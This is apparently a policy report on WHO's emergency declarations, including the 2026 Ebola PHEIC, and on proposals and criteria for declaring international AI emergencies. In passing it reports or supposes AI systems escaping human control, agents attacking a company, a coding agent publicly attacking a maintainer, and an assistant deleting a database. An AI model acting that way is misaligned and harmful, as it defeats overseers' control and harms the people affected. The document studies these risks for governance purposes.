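Under the Regulations, declaring a pandemic emergency triggers almost nothing beyond what a PHEIC already does. The Director-General can issue temporary recommendations at either level, and WHO's new duty over access to medicines applies at both. He weighs the same five factors for each determination. Whenever he determines that an event is a PHEIC, he must now also determine whether it is a pandemic emergency.

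A separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, sets out the practical consequences of declaring a pandemic emergency. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025. Drug companies that join its sharing system would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, and would donate at least half of that share. Governments decided not to open the treaty for signature until they had agreed on an annex on how the system would work, and the treaty was not in force when Ebola broke out in May 2026. If it takes effect, the higher tier will have large commercial consequences, as phase 6 did in 2009, and the people who advise on it can expect the same suspicion that advisers faced then.

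This link to the treaty probably explains much of why negotiators added a step above the PHEIC, although critics had asked for one below it. The treaty needed a legal trigger, and the Regulations had never defined a pandemic. March 2020 also suggested that ministers responded to the word "pandemic". The case for a lower step was weaker because its supporters had not shown what governments would do when WHO used it.

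A draft of the amendments included an "early action alert", which would have let the Director-General send governments information and non-binding advice about an event that he had determined was not a PHEIC. The adopted text omits it, but this made little practical difference because WHO can already publish information and advice about any outbreak.

### The evidence on 17 May 2026

The DRC's government declared an Ebola outbreak on Friday 15 May, according to EMJ's *79th World Health Assembly*. Tedros declared an international emergency early that Sunday, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda.

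WHO reported that, as of 16 May, laboratories had confirmed eight cases in Ituri, and the authorities had reported 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths there. Laboratories had also confirmed two cases in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours of each other. Both patients had travelled from the DRC and had no apparent link to each other, and one had died.

WHO made the declaration with only ten confirmed cases, whereas in the 2018–2019 outbreak it had waited until there were more than 2,500 confirmed and probable cases. Tedros argued that these ten pointed to many more. Eight of the first 13 samples, collected in several areas, were positive. Two unconnected travellers had fallen ill in the same foreign city at almost the same time, which would be unlikely if only a few dozen people were infected. At least four health workers had also died with symptoms suggesting haemorrhagic fever.

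Later evidence supported this reasoning. According to WHO, laboratories had confirmed 51 cases in the DRC by 20 May, and there were 139 suspected deaths. WHO official Anaïs Legand thought the outbreak had probably started a couple of months earlier (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *WHO*, Health Policy Watch).

WHO corrected its announcement on the day it appeared. The first version included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, in someone who had returned from Ituri. The national laboratory retested the patient and did not find the virus, so WHO replaced the sentence and added a note explaining the change. A case in Kinshasa would have been alarming, since the city is very large and about 1,700 kilometres from the outbreak. But the declaration did not depend on it, because the Kampala cases had already shown that the disease had crossed a border. If a committee had met that morning,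 it might well have relied on the same incorrect report.

Tedros gave reasons under each of the three parts of the PHEIC definition, which Mullen and colleagues had found committees often failed to do. He called the event extraordinary partly because its size was so uncertain, and partly because the Bundibugyo virus had no approved vaccine or treatment.

### Why it was not a pandemic emergency

Tedros gave no reasons for his second finding, that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. WHO gave none either when it announced on 22 May that the committee agreed with him.

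The omission matters because someone could have used WHO's own assessment to argue for declaring a pandemic emergency. WHO considered the DRC's neighbours to be at high risk, and the first condition requires only a high risk of wide spread to and within several countries.

The second condition was probably the obstacle. WHO (2026) explained in an August update that people with Ebola are not infectious until they have symptoms, and that the virus spreads through direct contact with body fluids. So a health system that can find patients and follow their contacts can usually stop it. The DRC's system was overwhelmed in places, but WHO had less reason to expect the same in several other countries at once.

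Events since then support the finding. Uganda stopped its outbreak at 20 cases. According to Tribune Online's *Ebola kills 70% of infected under-five children, WHO raises alarm*, Kenya had nine cases from one imported infection and Nigeria had one imported case. Neither had reported any more by mid-November. The disease has reached several countries, but it has spread widely only in the DRC.

Anderson's press report attributed WHO's risk ratings to the Emergency Committee, but WHO staff make them. On 22 May they rated the risk very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the region, and low for the rest of the world. These ratings are separate from the legal test, and a low global risk does not by itself settle whether an event is a pandemic emergency.

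### Declaring before the committee met

On 20 May Tedros told reporters that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency without waiting for a committee, and that he had done so "in view of the need for urgent action".

The WHO Director-General used the Article 12 route for cases where the affected government agrees that there is an emergency. WHO followed the article's wording on 17 May, announcing that a committee would advise on the recommendations and other matters.

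In his determination, Tedros cited the governments' information, the scientific evidence and his assessment of the risks, but not the committee's advice, since no committee had met. If Heath is right that the committee must advise first, the declaration was irregular. Tedros's reading, that it need not, fits the order of the steps better, and both affected governments had agreed to the declaration. Other governments may come to accept his reading simply because he acted on it.

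Declaring the PHEIC before the committee met saved two days. The committee met on 19 May, while governments were in Geneva for the World Health Assembly, and agreed that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. During those two days, WHO's advice to screen departing travellers and keep borders open was already circulating, though by 20 May the United States had barred citizens of the DRC and Uganda from entering. IPPS also started its 100-day countdown for vaccines, treatments and tests two days sooner.

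These are modest gains. The temporary recommendations still had to wait for the committee and came out on 22 May. Two days is very little compared with the couple of months in which the virus had probably been spreading undetected. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, complained that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing", and Tedros replied that governments detect outbreaks and WHO only supports them. Both were talking about the delay in detection, which an earlier declaration could not have shortened.

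WHO could also have acted quickly without skipping a step. The swine flu committee had met the day after staff began choosing its members, so a committee called on Friday 15 May might have met that weekend. But checking members' interests in a day is hard, and WHO's handling of those interests in 2009 had drawn criticism.

The more important gain was probably that the committee could not postpone the decision. Committees had advised against declaring Ebola emergencies in 2018 and 2019, and the COVID-19 committee's hesitation delayed that declaration by a week. By 19 May 2026, the members were considering an emergency that Tedros had declared two days earlier. To disagree, they would have had to advise him to withdraw the declaration while the world's health ministers were gathered in the same city.

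The main risk also comes from declaring an emergency before the committee meets. Lucille Blumberg, the South African professor who chaired the committee, told reporters that its "prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was an emergency. Those two aims are in tension. The members probably agreed because the evidence was strong, and suspected cases had more than doubled by then. But in a closer case, a committee that meets after the declaration is a weaker check than one that meets before it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether members sincerely agreed or were reluctant to embarrass the Director-General.

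Competition between agencies could strengthen the temptation to act before a committee meets. Africa CDC was still consulting its advisers about a continental emergency on 17 May, so WHO declared first, unlike in 2024. There is no evidence that this influenced Tedros, but a future Director-General might feel that waiting two days for a committee would let another agency declare first.

As a safeguard, this fast route requires the affected government's consent. If the DRC had objected, Tedros would have needed to go through the full committee procedure. Tedros said the DRC and Uganda were open about their outbreaks, but a government that wants to play one down can block the fast route, so it would probably not have helped in January 2020.

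Article 12 also sets no deadline for convening the committee after a declaration of this kind. Tedros convened it within two days, but the text would have allowed him to wait two weeks. If such a declaration lapsed unless the committee met within two or three days, that would remove much of the risk while keeping most of the speed.

### The reviews of August and November

The committee met again on 18 August for five hours. Tedros accepted its advice that the epidemic was still a PHEIC and still not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO reported that he kept the PHEIC in place after a third meeting on 17 November.

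| Decision | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths in the DRC | Confirmed cases reported by other countries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 8 | 80 suspected | Uganda 2 | PHEIC, not a pandemic emergency |
| 19 May (figures of 20 May) | 51 | 139 suspected | Uganda 2 | Committee agreed |
| 18 August (figures of 26 August) | 5,794 | 2,786 | Uganda 20, France 1 | No change |
| 18 November (figures of 17 November) | 11,613 | 5,678 | Kenya 9 and Nigeria 1 since August | Still a PHEIC |

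The August figures made this the largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded in the DRC. In a report WHO published on 28 August, the committee described the outbreak's rapid growth as "of grave concern". Kazinform's *世卫组织：刚果（金）埃博拉疫情仍构成突发公共卫生事件 但未达到“大流行”门槛* (2026) adds that modelling suggested the true number of infections could be three to four times the reported number. The committee warned that, unless the trend changed quickly, the epidemic could overtake the West African one, which had 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. It also saw no sign of a fundamental change in the virus or in how it spread, which may help explain why it did not recommend the higher tier.

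Tedros's recommendations of 24 August were more detailed than those of May, and WHO marked each one as new, modified or extended. Two of the new ones asked the DRC to speed up entry for foreign responders and customs clearance for their supplies. Another asked it to investigate every death outside a treatment centre. These requests suggest that routine administration, as well as the fighting, was slowing the response three months into the declared emergency.

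By November some of the first areas affected had improved, but the DRC was still reporting between 400 and 500 new infections a week. Laboratories able to test for the virus had increased from two to more than two dozen, and there were nearly 2,000 treatment beds. Violence had undone part of this progress. After an attack killed 66 civilians in Cantine-Aloya, health workers lost track of more than 1,000 contacts of patients. Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026) reports that WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care since the declaration, and puts the total by 24 November at more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths.

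### The PHEIC as the second-highest alarm

A PHEIC is no longer the highest alert WHO can declare, although the amendments did not change its definition. Tedros now describes the pandemic emergency as the "highest classification", and Anderson accordingly called the Ebola declaration WHO's second-highest level of alert.

A Director-General may find it easier to declare a PHEIC over an outbreak with ten confirmed cases now that a stronger alarm is available. The new tier would then have unintentionally given critics something like the middle level they wanted. The speed of the 2026 declaration is consistent with this, but Tedros attributed it to the danger of the outbreak, and the lack of a vaccine is enough to explain it.

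The drawback is that each declaration below the higher tier now comes with an official finding that the event is not a pandemic emergency. The headlines of Anderson's article and Kazinform's report both stated that the outbreak was not a pandemic or had not reached that threshold. Readers could easily conclude that the danger was modest, but the finding mainly reflects how many countries the disease is spreading in. In August, WHO's committee warned that an epidemic might become the deadliest Ebola outbreak in history and still, correctly, advised against the higher tier.

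It is too early to know whether this has affected the response. The quick pledges in May suggest that donors did not treat the lower tier as a reason to do nothing, though they soon withdrew much of the money. The finding that the outbreak is unlikely to spread worldwide may also have dissuaded some governments from closing their borders. WHO could reduce the misunderstanding with little effort by publishing its reasons on each of the four conditions, as it did in May for the three parts of the PHEIC definition.

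## 2023–2026: proposals for declaring AI emergencies

While governments were revising WHO's system for declaring health emergencies, others began planning for emergencies caused by AI, and several of them cite WHO as a model. They mostly want governments to agree in advance on definitions, contacts and procedures. Hardly any of them specify who would declare an emergency.

### The UN's advisory body

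In 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI. Their interim report, that December, listed coordinating emergency responses among the tasks international institutions might have to take on. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made more modest recommendations: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a small AI office in the UN secretariat and help for poorer countries. The experts discussed a stronger agency that could monitor and enforce rules, but thought governments might need one only if the risks became more serious. They did not propose giving anyone the power to declare an AI emergency.

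They found that only seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all seven of the main AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 had taken part in none, which helps explain why so many later proposals go through the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) repeats this count. WHO's Regulations have 196 parties, so almost every government that receives a health declaration has accepted the rules behind it. If one of the existing AI groups declared an emergency, most governments would not be members of that group.

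The General Assembly later created both the scientific panel and the dialogue. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was due to present a preliminary report. The panel's job is to assess the state of the evidence at regular intervals, so it is not a close equivalent of an Emergency Committee, which meets at short notice to judge one event.

In September 2024 a group of AI experts asked governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). China is extending its general emergency framework, which has four phases (prevent, warn, respond and recover), to cover advanced AI, but the mechanisms for the first two phases are still under development. The paper suggests filling that gap with the safety policies that AI companies already use, under which a company tests a model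 for dangerous capabilities before release and plans stricter safeguards for higher levels of danger. This would give China a domestic warning system but would not oblige it to warn other countries.

### The Future Society and the idea of a playbook

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, argued for comprehensive response protocols for cases in which people can no longer control an AI system. The same year, The Future Society took a broader view and called for an emergency playbook, a set of procedures that governments would agree on and rehearse before they needed it.

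*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* explains that the playbook distinguishes between failures of safety and reliability, breaches of security and privacy, and malicious use. Each would need a different response. For example, if a coding assistant deletes a company's database, engineers have to find the fault, but if a criminal uses AI to attack a bank, the police also have to respond. Health officials rarely face this problem at the start of an outbreak, because doctors and laboratories lead the response whatever the virus turns out to be.

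At its 2025 meeting in Athens, The Future Society held two sets of closed discussions. One was about "red lines", limits that no AI system or developer should cross, and how diplomats might make them measurable and enforceable. The other was about the institutions governments would need to prevent or prepare for serious incidents. A crossed red line would be an obvious reason to raise an alarm, but many emergencies, such as one caused by a faulty update to a hospital system, could happen without anyone doing anything forbidden.

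The organisation's most detailed proposal came in 2026, in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. The report calls existing ways of sharing information about cross-border risks and responding to them "inadequate" and sets out six pillars for a better system. Caio Vieira Machado, who also worked on the escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues, co-wrote the report.

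The Future Society says its programme on incidents covers common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning systems and coordinated response. The list does not include a power to declare an emergency. The closest item is early warning, but unlike a declaration, a warning can be shared privately between governments.

### The report that cites the Emergency Committee

Only one of these proposals, a World Internet Conference report dated November 2025, names WHO's Emergency Committee as a model for stopping AI development. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Chinese companies, universities and state bodies and some from abroad.

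The contributors worry about extreme risks that no single country could manage, and say the world has no mechanism it could start quickly to halt dangerous research. They propose "rapid multinational coordination protocols", which would, for example, suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze flows of money. An appendix lists a precedent for each proposal. For this one it gives "WHO's IHR Emergency Committee mechanism", with the note "rapid emergency response".

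The Emergency Committee only advises the Director-General, whose recommendations do not bind governments, so neither can do any of these three things. In August 2026, three months into the Ebola emergency, WHO was still asking the DRC to speed up customs clearance for responders' supplies. WHO's lack of binding power here makes it a poor precedent for an organisation that could freeze bank accounts or close a laboratory.

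World Internet Conference contributors make a similar mistake in the body of the report, describing the Regulations as a binding framework that covers emergency quarantine and resource allocation. The Regulations give WHO no power to order either.

The appendix can be read more charitably, since the note mentions only speed. The record on speed is still mixed, because the COVID-19 committee took eight days to advise a declaration and Tedros did not wait for a committee in May 2026.

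The contributors seem to know that they need an institution stronger than WHO. They write that the world cannot simply copy existing institutions for AI, and they recommend a UN platform with a General Assembly mandate and some authority to implement and oversee rules. Countries would gradually take on obligations to it through international conventions, which would supply the power to halt a deployment if governments ever agreed to them. The comparison with the Emergency Committee adds little to this plan and makes it sound more familiar and less demanding than it is.

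Their proposal also does not include a power to declare an emergency. Its closest equivalent is a system of graded consultation. The UN's scientific panel would help identify and classify risks. Experts would discuss routine risks, and ministers or heads of government would meet about the most serious ones. This resembles the intermediate alert that the COVID-19 committee asked for, except that each grade would specify who should meet.

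### Truby's emergency plan

Around the end of 2025, Jon Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law at the National University of Singapore, published *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* in TIME. In it he asks who decides when an AI incident has become an international emergency, and imagines a morning when the internet flickers, card payments fail and ambulances go to the wrong address. He thinks engineers already know how to patch servers and restore networks, but governments lack a plan for keeping public trust and diplomatic contact when AI is at the centre of the trouble.

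His first step is a shared definition of an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by AI, that risks severe harm across borders and that no single country could cope with alone. Governments could act on the suspicion that AI was involved, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage. The "extraordinary" and international elements are close to the definition of a PHEIC, but the requirement that no country could cope alone is stricter, since WHO can declare an emergency while the affected country is still coping.

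The rest of the plan has five parts:

- common triggers and a basic scale of severity, so that officials know when to raise an international alert;
- a named global coordinator who can call people together quickly;
- reporting systems that let countries and companies exchange information within minutes;
- ways of reaching the public that do not depend on the internet, such as authenticated radio messages;
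- a list of measures for containing the harm, such as slowing down high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

Truby wants the UN to oversee these preparations but argues that "new, complicated institutions" are unnecessary because the parts already exist in other fields. He points to WHO's power to declare health emergencies, treaties that require countries to report nuclear accidents, agreements that speed up the use of satellite equipment in disasters, and the round-the-clock contact points that police forces keep for cybercrime.

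Most of these would be fairly easy to transfer. Governments could appoint contact points for AI emergencies now, as Truby asks them all to do. WHO's power would be harder to transfer because it belongs to an office that governments created and whose holder they elect. Truby doesn't say whether his coordinator would have such power. The coordinator could perhaps act with very little formal authority, as WHO did during SARS. But by then WHO was more than fifty years old and employed doctors whom governments knew. A new AI coordinator would need to earn that kind of trust before the first emergency.

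In a second TIME article he considers a scenario in which an AI system more capable than people escapes human control. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his proposal as a UN-backed framework with warning signs, triggers, shutdown measures and one authorised channel for communicating with the system. He also asks who could legitimately speak for humanity in negotiations with it. WHO offers no guidance on that, because its emergencies do not involve negotiating with a virus. The proposal again has triggers, but the summary does not identify who would decide that they had been met.

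The forum post on crisis preparedness repeats the three central questions of Truby's first article almost word for word, without naming him, so it should not count as independent support for his view. However, its author has five years of experience in humanitarian relief and suggests a model that the others overlook. After the poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, aid organisations divided their work into "clusters" such as shelter, health and telecommunications, and gave each one a lead agency in advance, so that responsibilities are clear when a disaster strikes. For AI, a lead agency chosen beforehand could start work while governments were still arguing about whether the event was an emergency.

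### Chatham House: using the next crisis

Four researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, doubt that governments could agree on a plan if somebody drew up a good one, as the proposals so far assume. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, that China will not let outsiders inspect its companies' models, and that middle-sized countries fear losing access to the technology. They conclude that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging, and that governments should prepare beforehand.

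They support this with historical examples. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. WHO's own history partly fits too. SARS won support for health regulations that were already in progress, but the changes after COVID-19 were slower and more contested. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

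Their main recommendation is to write treaties in advance. These would be "off-the-shelf" agreements in separable parts, with red lines already included, that governments could adopt quickly once a crisis had changed their minds. They also recommend:

- giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to crises, with the money to carry it out;
- building technical means of intervention, such as procedures for shutting a model down;
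- setting up confidential channels between governments, like the telephone lines of the Cold War;
- getting companies to share more of what they know, since they hold most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails.

Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a power to declare an AI emergency, although only at the national level. Governments would decide in advance who may make decisions in an AI crisis and under what conditions, and those decisions would remain subject to democratic control. This is more like an ordinary state of emergency than a PHEIC, because the designated official could order people to act.

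Chatham House suggests international protocols that organisations could start using without waiting for all governments to agree. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital office could draw up a protocol for cross-border incidents. Each organisation would act when a crisis affected its field.

This arrangement avoids the diplomatic deadlock, but several bodies could then declare emergencies, each using its own criteria. WHO and Africa CDC disagreed in this way over mpox in late 2025, with little visible harm because the disease was worse in Africa. A failure that spread from banks to hospitals to power grids within a day would be harder to divide among separate bodies, and the Financial Stability Board might well be dealing with its part of the crisis before anyone noticed that the other parts had the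 same cause.

### Chesterman and Hall: an agency first

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain evidence about AI, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and provide a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both took part in the UN advisory body, but by July 2026 they wanted to go further than its final report had.

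Chesterman and Hall disagree with Chatham House less than it seems, because both want institutions ready before a disaster. They differ on whether an agency would be worth having without the United States and China. Chesterman and Hall think it would. They propose that a coalition of willing countries start one, naming Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the candidates, and they would not let the two largest AI powers delay the process. Wilkinson and colleagues stress how little such countries can do about companies based elsewhere. Chesterman and Hall have the better argument on testing standards and incident reports, which are useful even to a few countries. They may not have the better argument on an alarm, because an American or Chinese company would probably have the first information about an emergency.

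Their agency would not license AI models, and none of its listed tasks would let it declare an emergency. They wrote partly in response to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called that month for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum. They objected that his article did not mention the UN.

These proposals overlap in their authors as well as their ideas. Hall also contributed to the World Internet Conference report, and Machado contributed to two of the papers from The Future Society's circle. The number of publications therefore overstates how many people have independently reached the same view.

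| Proposal | What would start a response | Who would act | Power to declare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body, 2024 | Not specified | No emergency body | No |
| The Future Society, 2025–2026 | Early warnings and shared incident reports | Governments, in coordination | No |
| World Internet Conference, 2025 | A potentially catastrophic risk | Governments, through a UN platform | No, but measures to halt AI work |
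| Truby, about the end of 2025 | Agreed triggers and a scale of severity | A global coordinator under the UN | Not assigned to anyone |
| Chatham House, 2026 | Triggers set in advance by each country | National authorities, and international bodies in their own fields | National only |
| Chesterman and Hall, 2026 | Not specified | An international AI agency, for evidence and standards | No |

WHO's experience suggests that agreed triggers for AI emergencies would not remove the need for someone with the power to declare one. WHO's definition of an emergency is itself a trigger, and committees have applied it inconsistently. Someone has to decide whether a trigger applies, and the decision is hardest at the start, when the facts are least clear. A trigger could work without such a person only if it were a number that everyone would read the same way, such as a count of hospitals affected,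 and nobody proposing one for AI has yet shown that such a number would identify the right events.

### The autumn of 2026

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council about the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported that month. The Council is the only UN body that can order every member state to act, for example by freezing assets, so it already has something like the power that the World Internet Conference contributors sought in the Emergency Committee. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The two men also spoke only as witnesses, and a briefing creates no new authority.

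Two days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. About two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chatham House had recommended such channels in March. The timing fits its argument that governments cooperate after a shock, though the two governments had other reasons to talk.

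The two countries gave different names to the wider talks accompanying the channel. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in September 2026, while the Chinese statement reported by The Express Tribune the same month called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel like this lets one government warn the other in private, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two countries that matter most. But it does not involve a public declaration, and other UN governments would learn of an emergency only if one of the two chose to tell them.

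Other governments and scientists called for broader measures. Finland, Norway and several other countries proposed an international agency for AI, and on 13 October a group of scientists published a letter asking for an oversight body and a registry of incidents. WHO collects reports from many countries, identifies related ones, and publicly declares when they amount to an emergency. A registry would help with collecting and connecting reports, but the agency or the oversight body could declare an emergency only if its founders wrote that power into its mandate.

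## What would count as an AI emergency

Any body with the power to declare AI emergencies would need a test for recognising one. The obvious starting point is the definition of a PHEIC, which is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated response. Each of the three parts of this definition works less well for harm caused by an AI system than for a virus.

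### The three-part test applied to AI

Health officials can call an outbreak extraordinary because they know roughly what is ordinary, such as how many people catch influenza in a normal winter. Nobody has comparable figures for AI incidents. So many of them are the first of their kind that a committee could call almost any serious one unusual or unexpected. The standard would also quickly become harder to meet, since a tenth attack by autonomous AI agents would surprise people less than the first but might do more damage. Gomez and colleagues, who propose the most detailed escalation criteria so far, considered including novelty but rejected it because novelty alone does not justify an international response.

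The criterion of international spread is harder to apply to AI. A disease reaches a new country when an infected person or animal carries it there, and officials can often date its arrival. A popular AI service is already available in most countries, so a fault in it can harm people in all of them at once without spreading from one to another. This happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Requiring international reach would therefore exclude very few faults in widely used systems.

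Gomez and colleagues describe three ways in which harm from AI can spread:

- Many products fail together because they depend on the same faulty model.
- People copy a harmful ability, for example by stealing a model or repeating a technique.
- Harm grows out of the way AI systems and their users interact, although no single system causes it.

Copying is the closest to contagion, but a stolen model may be on servers in ten countries before it has a single victim.

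Whether an event needs a coordinated response depends on who can stop it. A developer may be able to end a problem in fifty countries by withdrawing a faulty update, but neither the developer nor its government can recall a stolen copy of a model alone. Some AI emergencies could also be over before a committee met, because governments usually need hours or days to coordinate across borders. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in share values within fifteen minutes. Only automatic measures prepared in advance, like the circuit breakers that halt trading, would help in such cases.

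A committee would also have to decide whether AI was involved. WHO can declare an emergency over an outbreak whose cause nobody has identified, because a cluster of unexplained deaths is a health matter whatever the cause. A power cut would concern an AI committee only if an AI system contributed to it, and engineers may take weeks to find out.

### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI law, incident databases and fields such as health, banking and nuclear safety, and kept eight. Assessors work through these in order to decide whether to escalate an incident, issue an alert or discard it. Escalating means mobilising governments internationally, while an alert offers other countries information or support. Any response to a discarded incident is left to the company or country concerned.

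1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor? If the evidence is unclear, assessors keep the incident under review while they look for more.
2. **Scope.** Is the system in a field that the rules exclude, such as defence? Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system? Any "yes" means escalation.
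4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors add up the harm and judge the group.
5. **Severity.** Has it caused harm in one of ten categories, which include injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms? Assessors rate the harm from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 in any category means escalation.
6. **Spread.** Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. If harm is still spreading across borders, assessors escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issue an alert.
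7. **Permanent damage.** Has a contained incident done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries? If so, they escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Would the incident have been severe if nobody had averted it, and could the same failure occur elsewhere? If so, they issue an alert. If not, they discard it.

Unlike the PHEIC definition, the criteria don't require an event to threaten other countries. A severity rating of 4 is enough for escalation even if the harm stays within one country that can handle it. This conflicts with the paper's argument that a severe incident within one country's capacity is a domestic matter. An emergency body would probably want to add a test of whether the affected country needs help.

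Assessors use their most formal method for permanent damage. They ask in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore it technically and repair the effects on society. At each stage they estimate D, the share of the original state that cannot be recovered, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the developer cannot regain control, D is 1 for that stage and for the technical and social stages.

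D also appears in a formula for the total loss, (C × N × D) + R, where C is the cost to each victim, N is the number of victims and R is the cost of reaching a new normal. In a hypothetical case where a fault costs 200 hospitals $1 million each, half of it unrecoverable, and they spend $20 million in total adapting, the loss is $120 million. In the first hours, assessors would ignore the formula and use the highest D consistent with the early reports, because downgrading an incident too soon can rule out some responses.

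### The results on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten real cases, choosing them to cover different kinds of risk.

| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, some of minors | Escalate |
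| Psychological harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaign | Military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news in several countries | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A pro-Kremlin network published articles for AI developers' systems to collect, and chatbots repeated its claims | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers found 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents on the Moltbook platform | Alert |
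| Defamation by an agent | A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot, India | Police stopped the plot, and nobody confirmed that AI had helped | Discard |
| Military targeting | The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets in Gaza | Discard |
| School shooting, Canada | OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about violent chats that its systems had flagged | Discard |

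The criteria worked best on events with a clear beginning in which investigators could trace what the AI system had done, and were less reliable on other events. Gomez and colleagues propose no excluded fields, yet they used an exclusion to discard the military case, whose severity they estimated at the highest level. They also explain the escalation of the deepfake case in two ways. In one passage they write that the combined harm was severe enough, and in another that it stayed below level 4 in every category and the case escalated because it crossed borders.

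If the people who wrote the test can reach the same result in two different ways, a committee under pressure could easily reach different results. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge differently and suggest trying the criteria in exercises with several organisations.

### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues used the ten cases and a comparison of existing laws to identify four design patterns that could make officials miss emergencies. One is requiring reports only after an incident has caused confirmed harm. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, a leak of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer will know that its weights were stolen but may never learn what the thieves did with them.

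Gomez and colleagues propose three immediate triggers that they think justify escalation before any confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, or nobody can see both the danger and its effects. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado, two members of the team, suggest working out who can observe each stage of an incident and setting the trigger at a stage that somebody can see.

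Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell WHO about any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new human influenza, however mild. The Director-General still decides whether the case is an emergency. The same division would suit AI. Companies could automatically report every suspected theft of a dangerous model, and someone would then judge whether to declare an emergency. This would limit the false alarms that worry people who put credibility ahead of precaution.

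The trigger for loss of control needs tighter wording. Read literally, it would make every public release of a model's weights an international emergency, because the company can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Limiting the trigger to systems that their developer meant to keep under its control would avoid this.

### Small incidents that add up

Another pattern is to assess each incident separately. A single deepfake may rate 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues suggest that millions together could rate 4 or 5. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so smaller incidents don't qualify even if their combined harm is greater.

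Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a root cause and occur close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. They adapt the idea from EU rules that require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause and occur within six months.

The windows look like reasonable guesses that would need revising with experience. Finding the patterns is harder. A company can match faults in its own systems but can't see its competitors' faults, so only a central body with reports from many companies could match faults across them. Even that would not always be enough, since intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered the Russian campaign, which left no trace in any developer's data.

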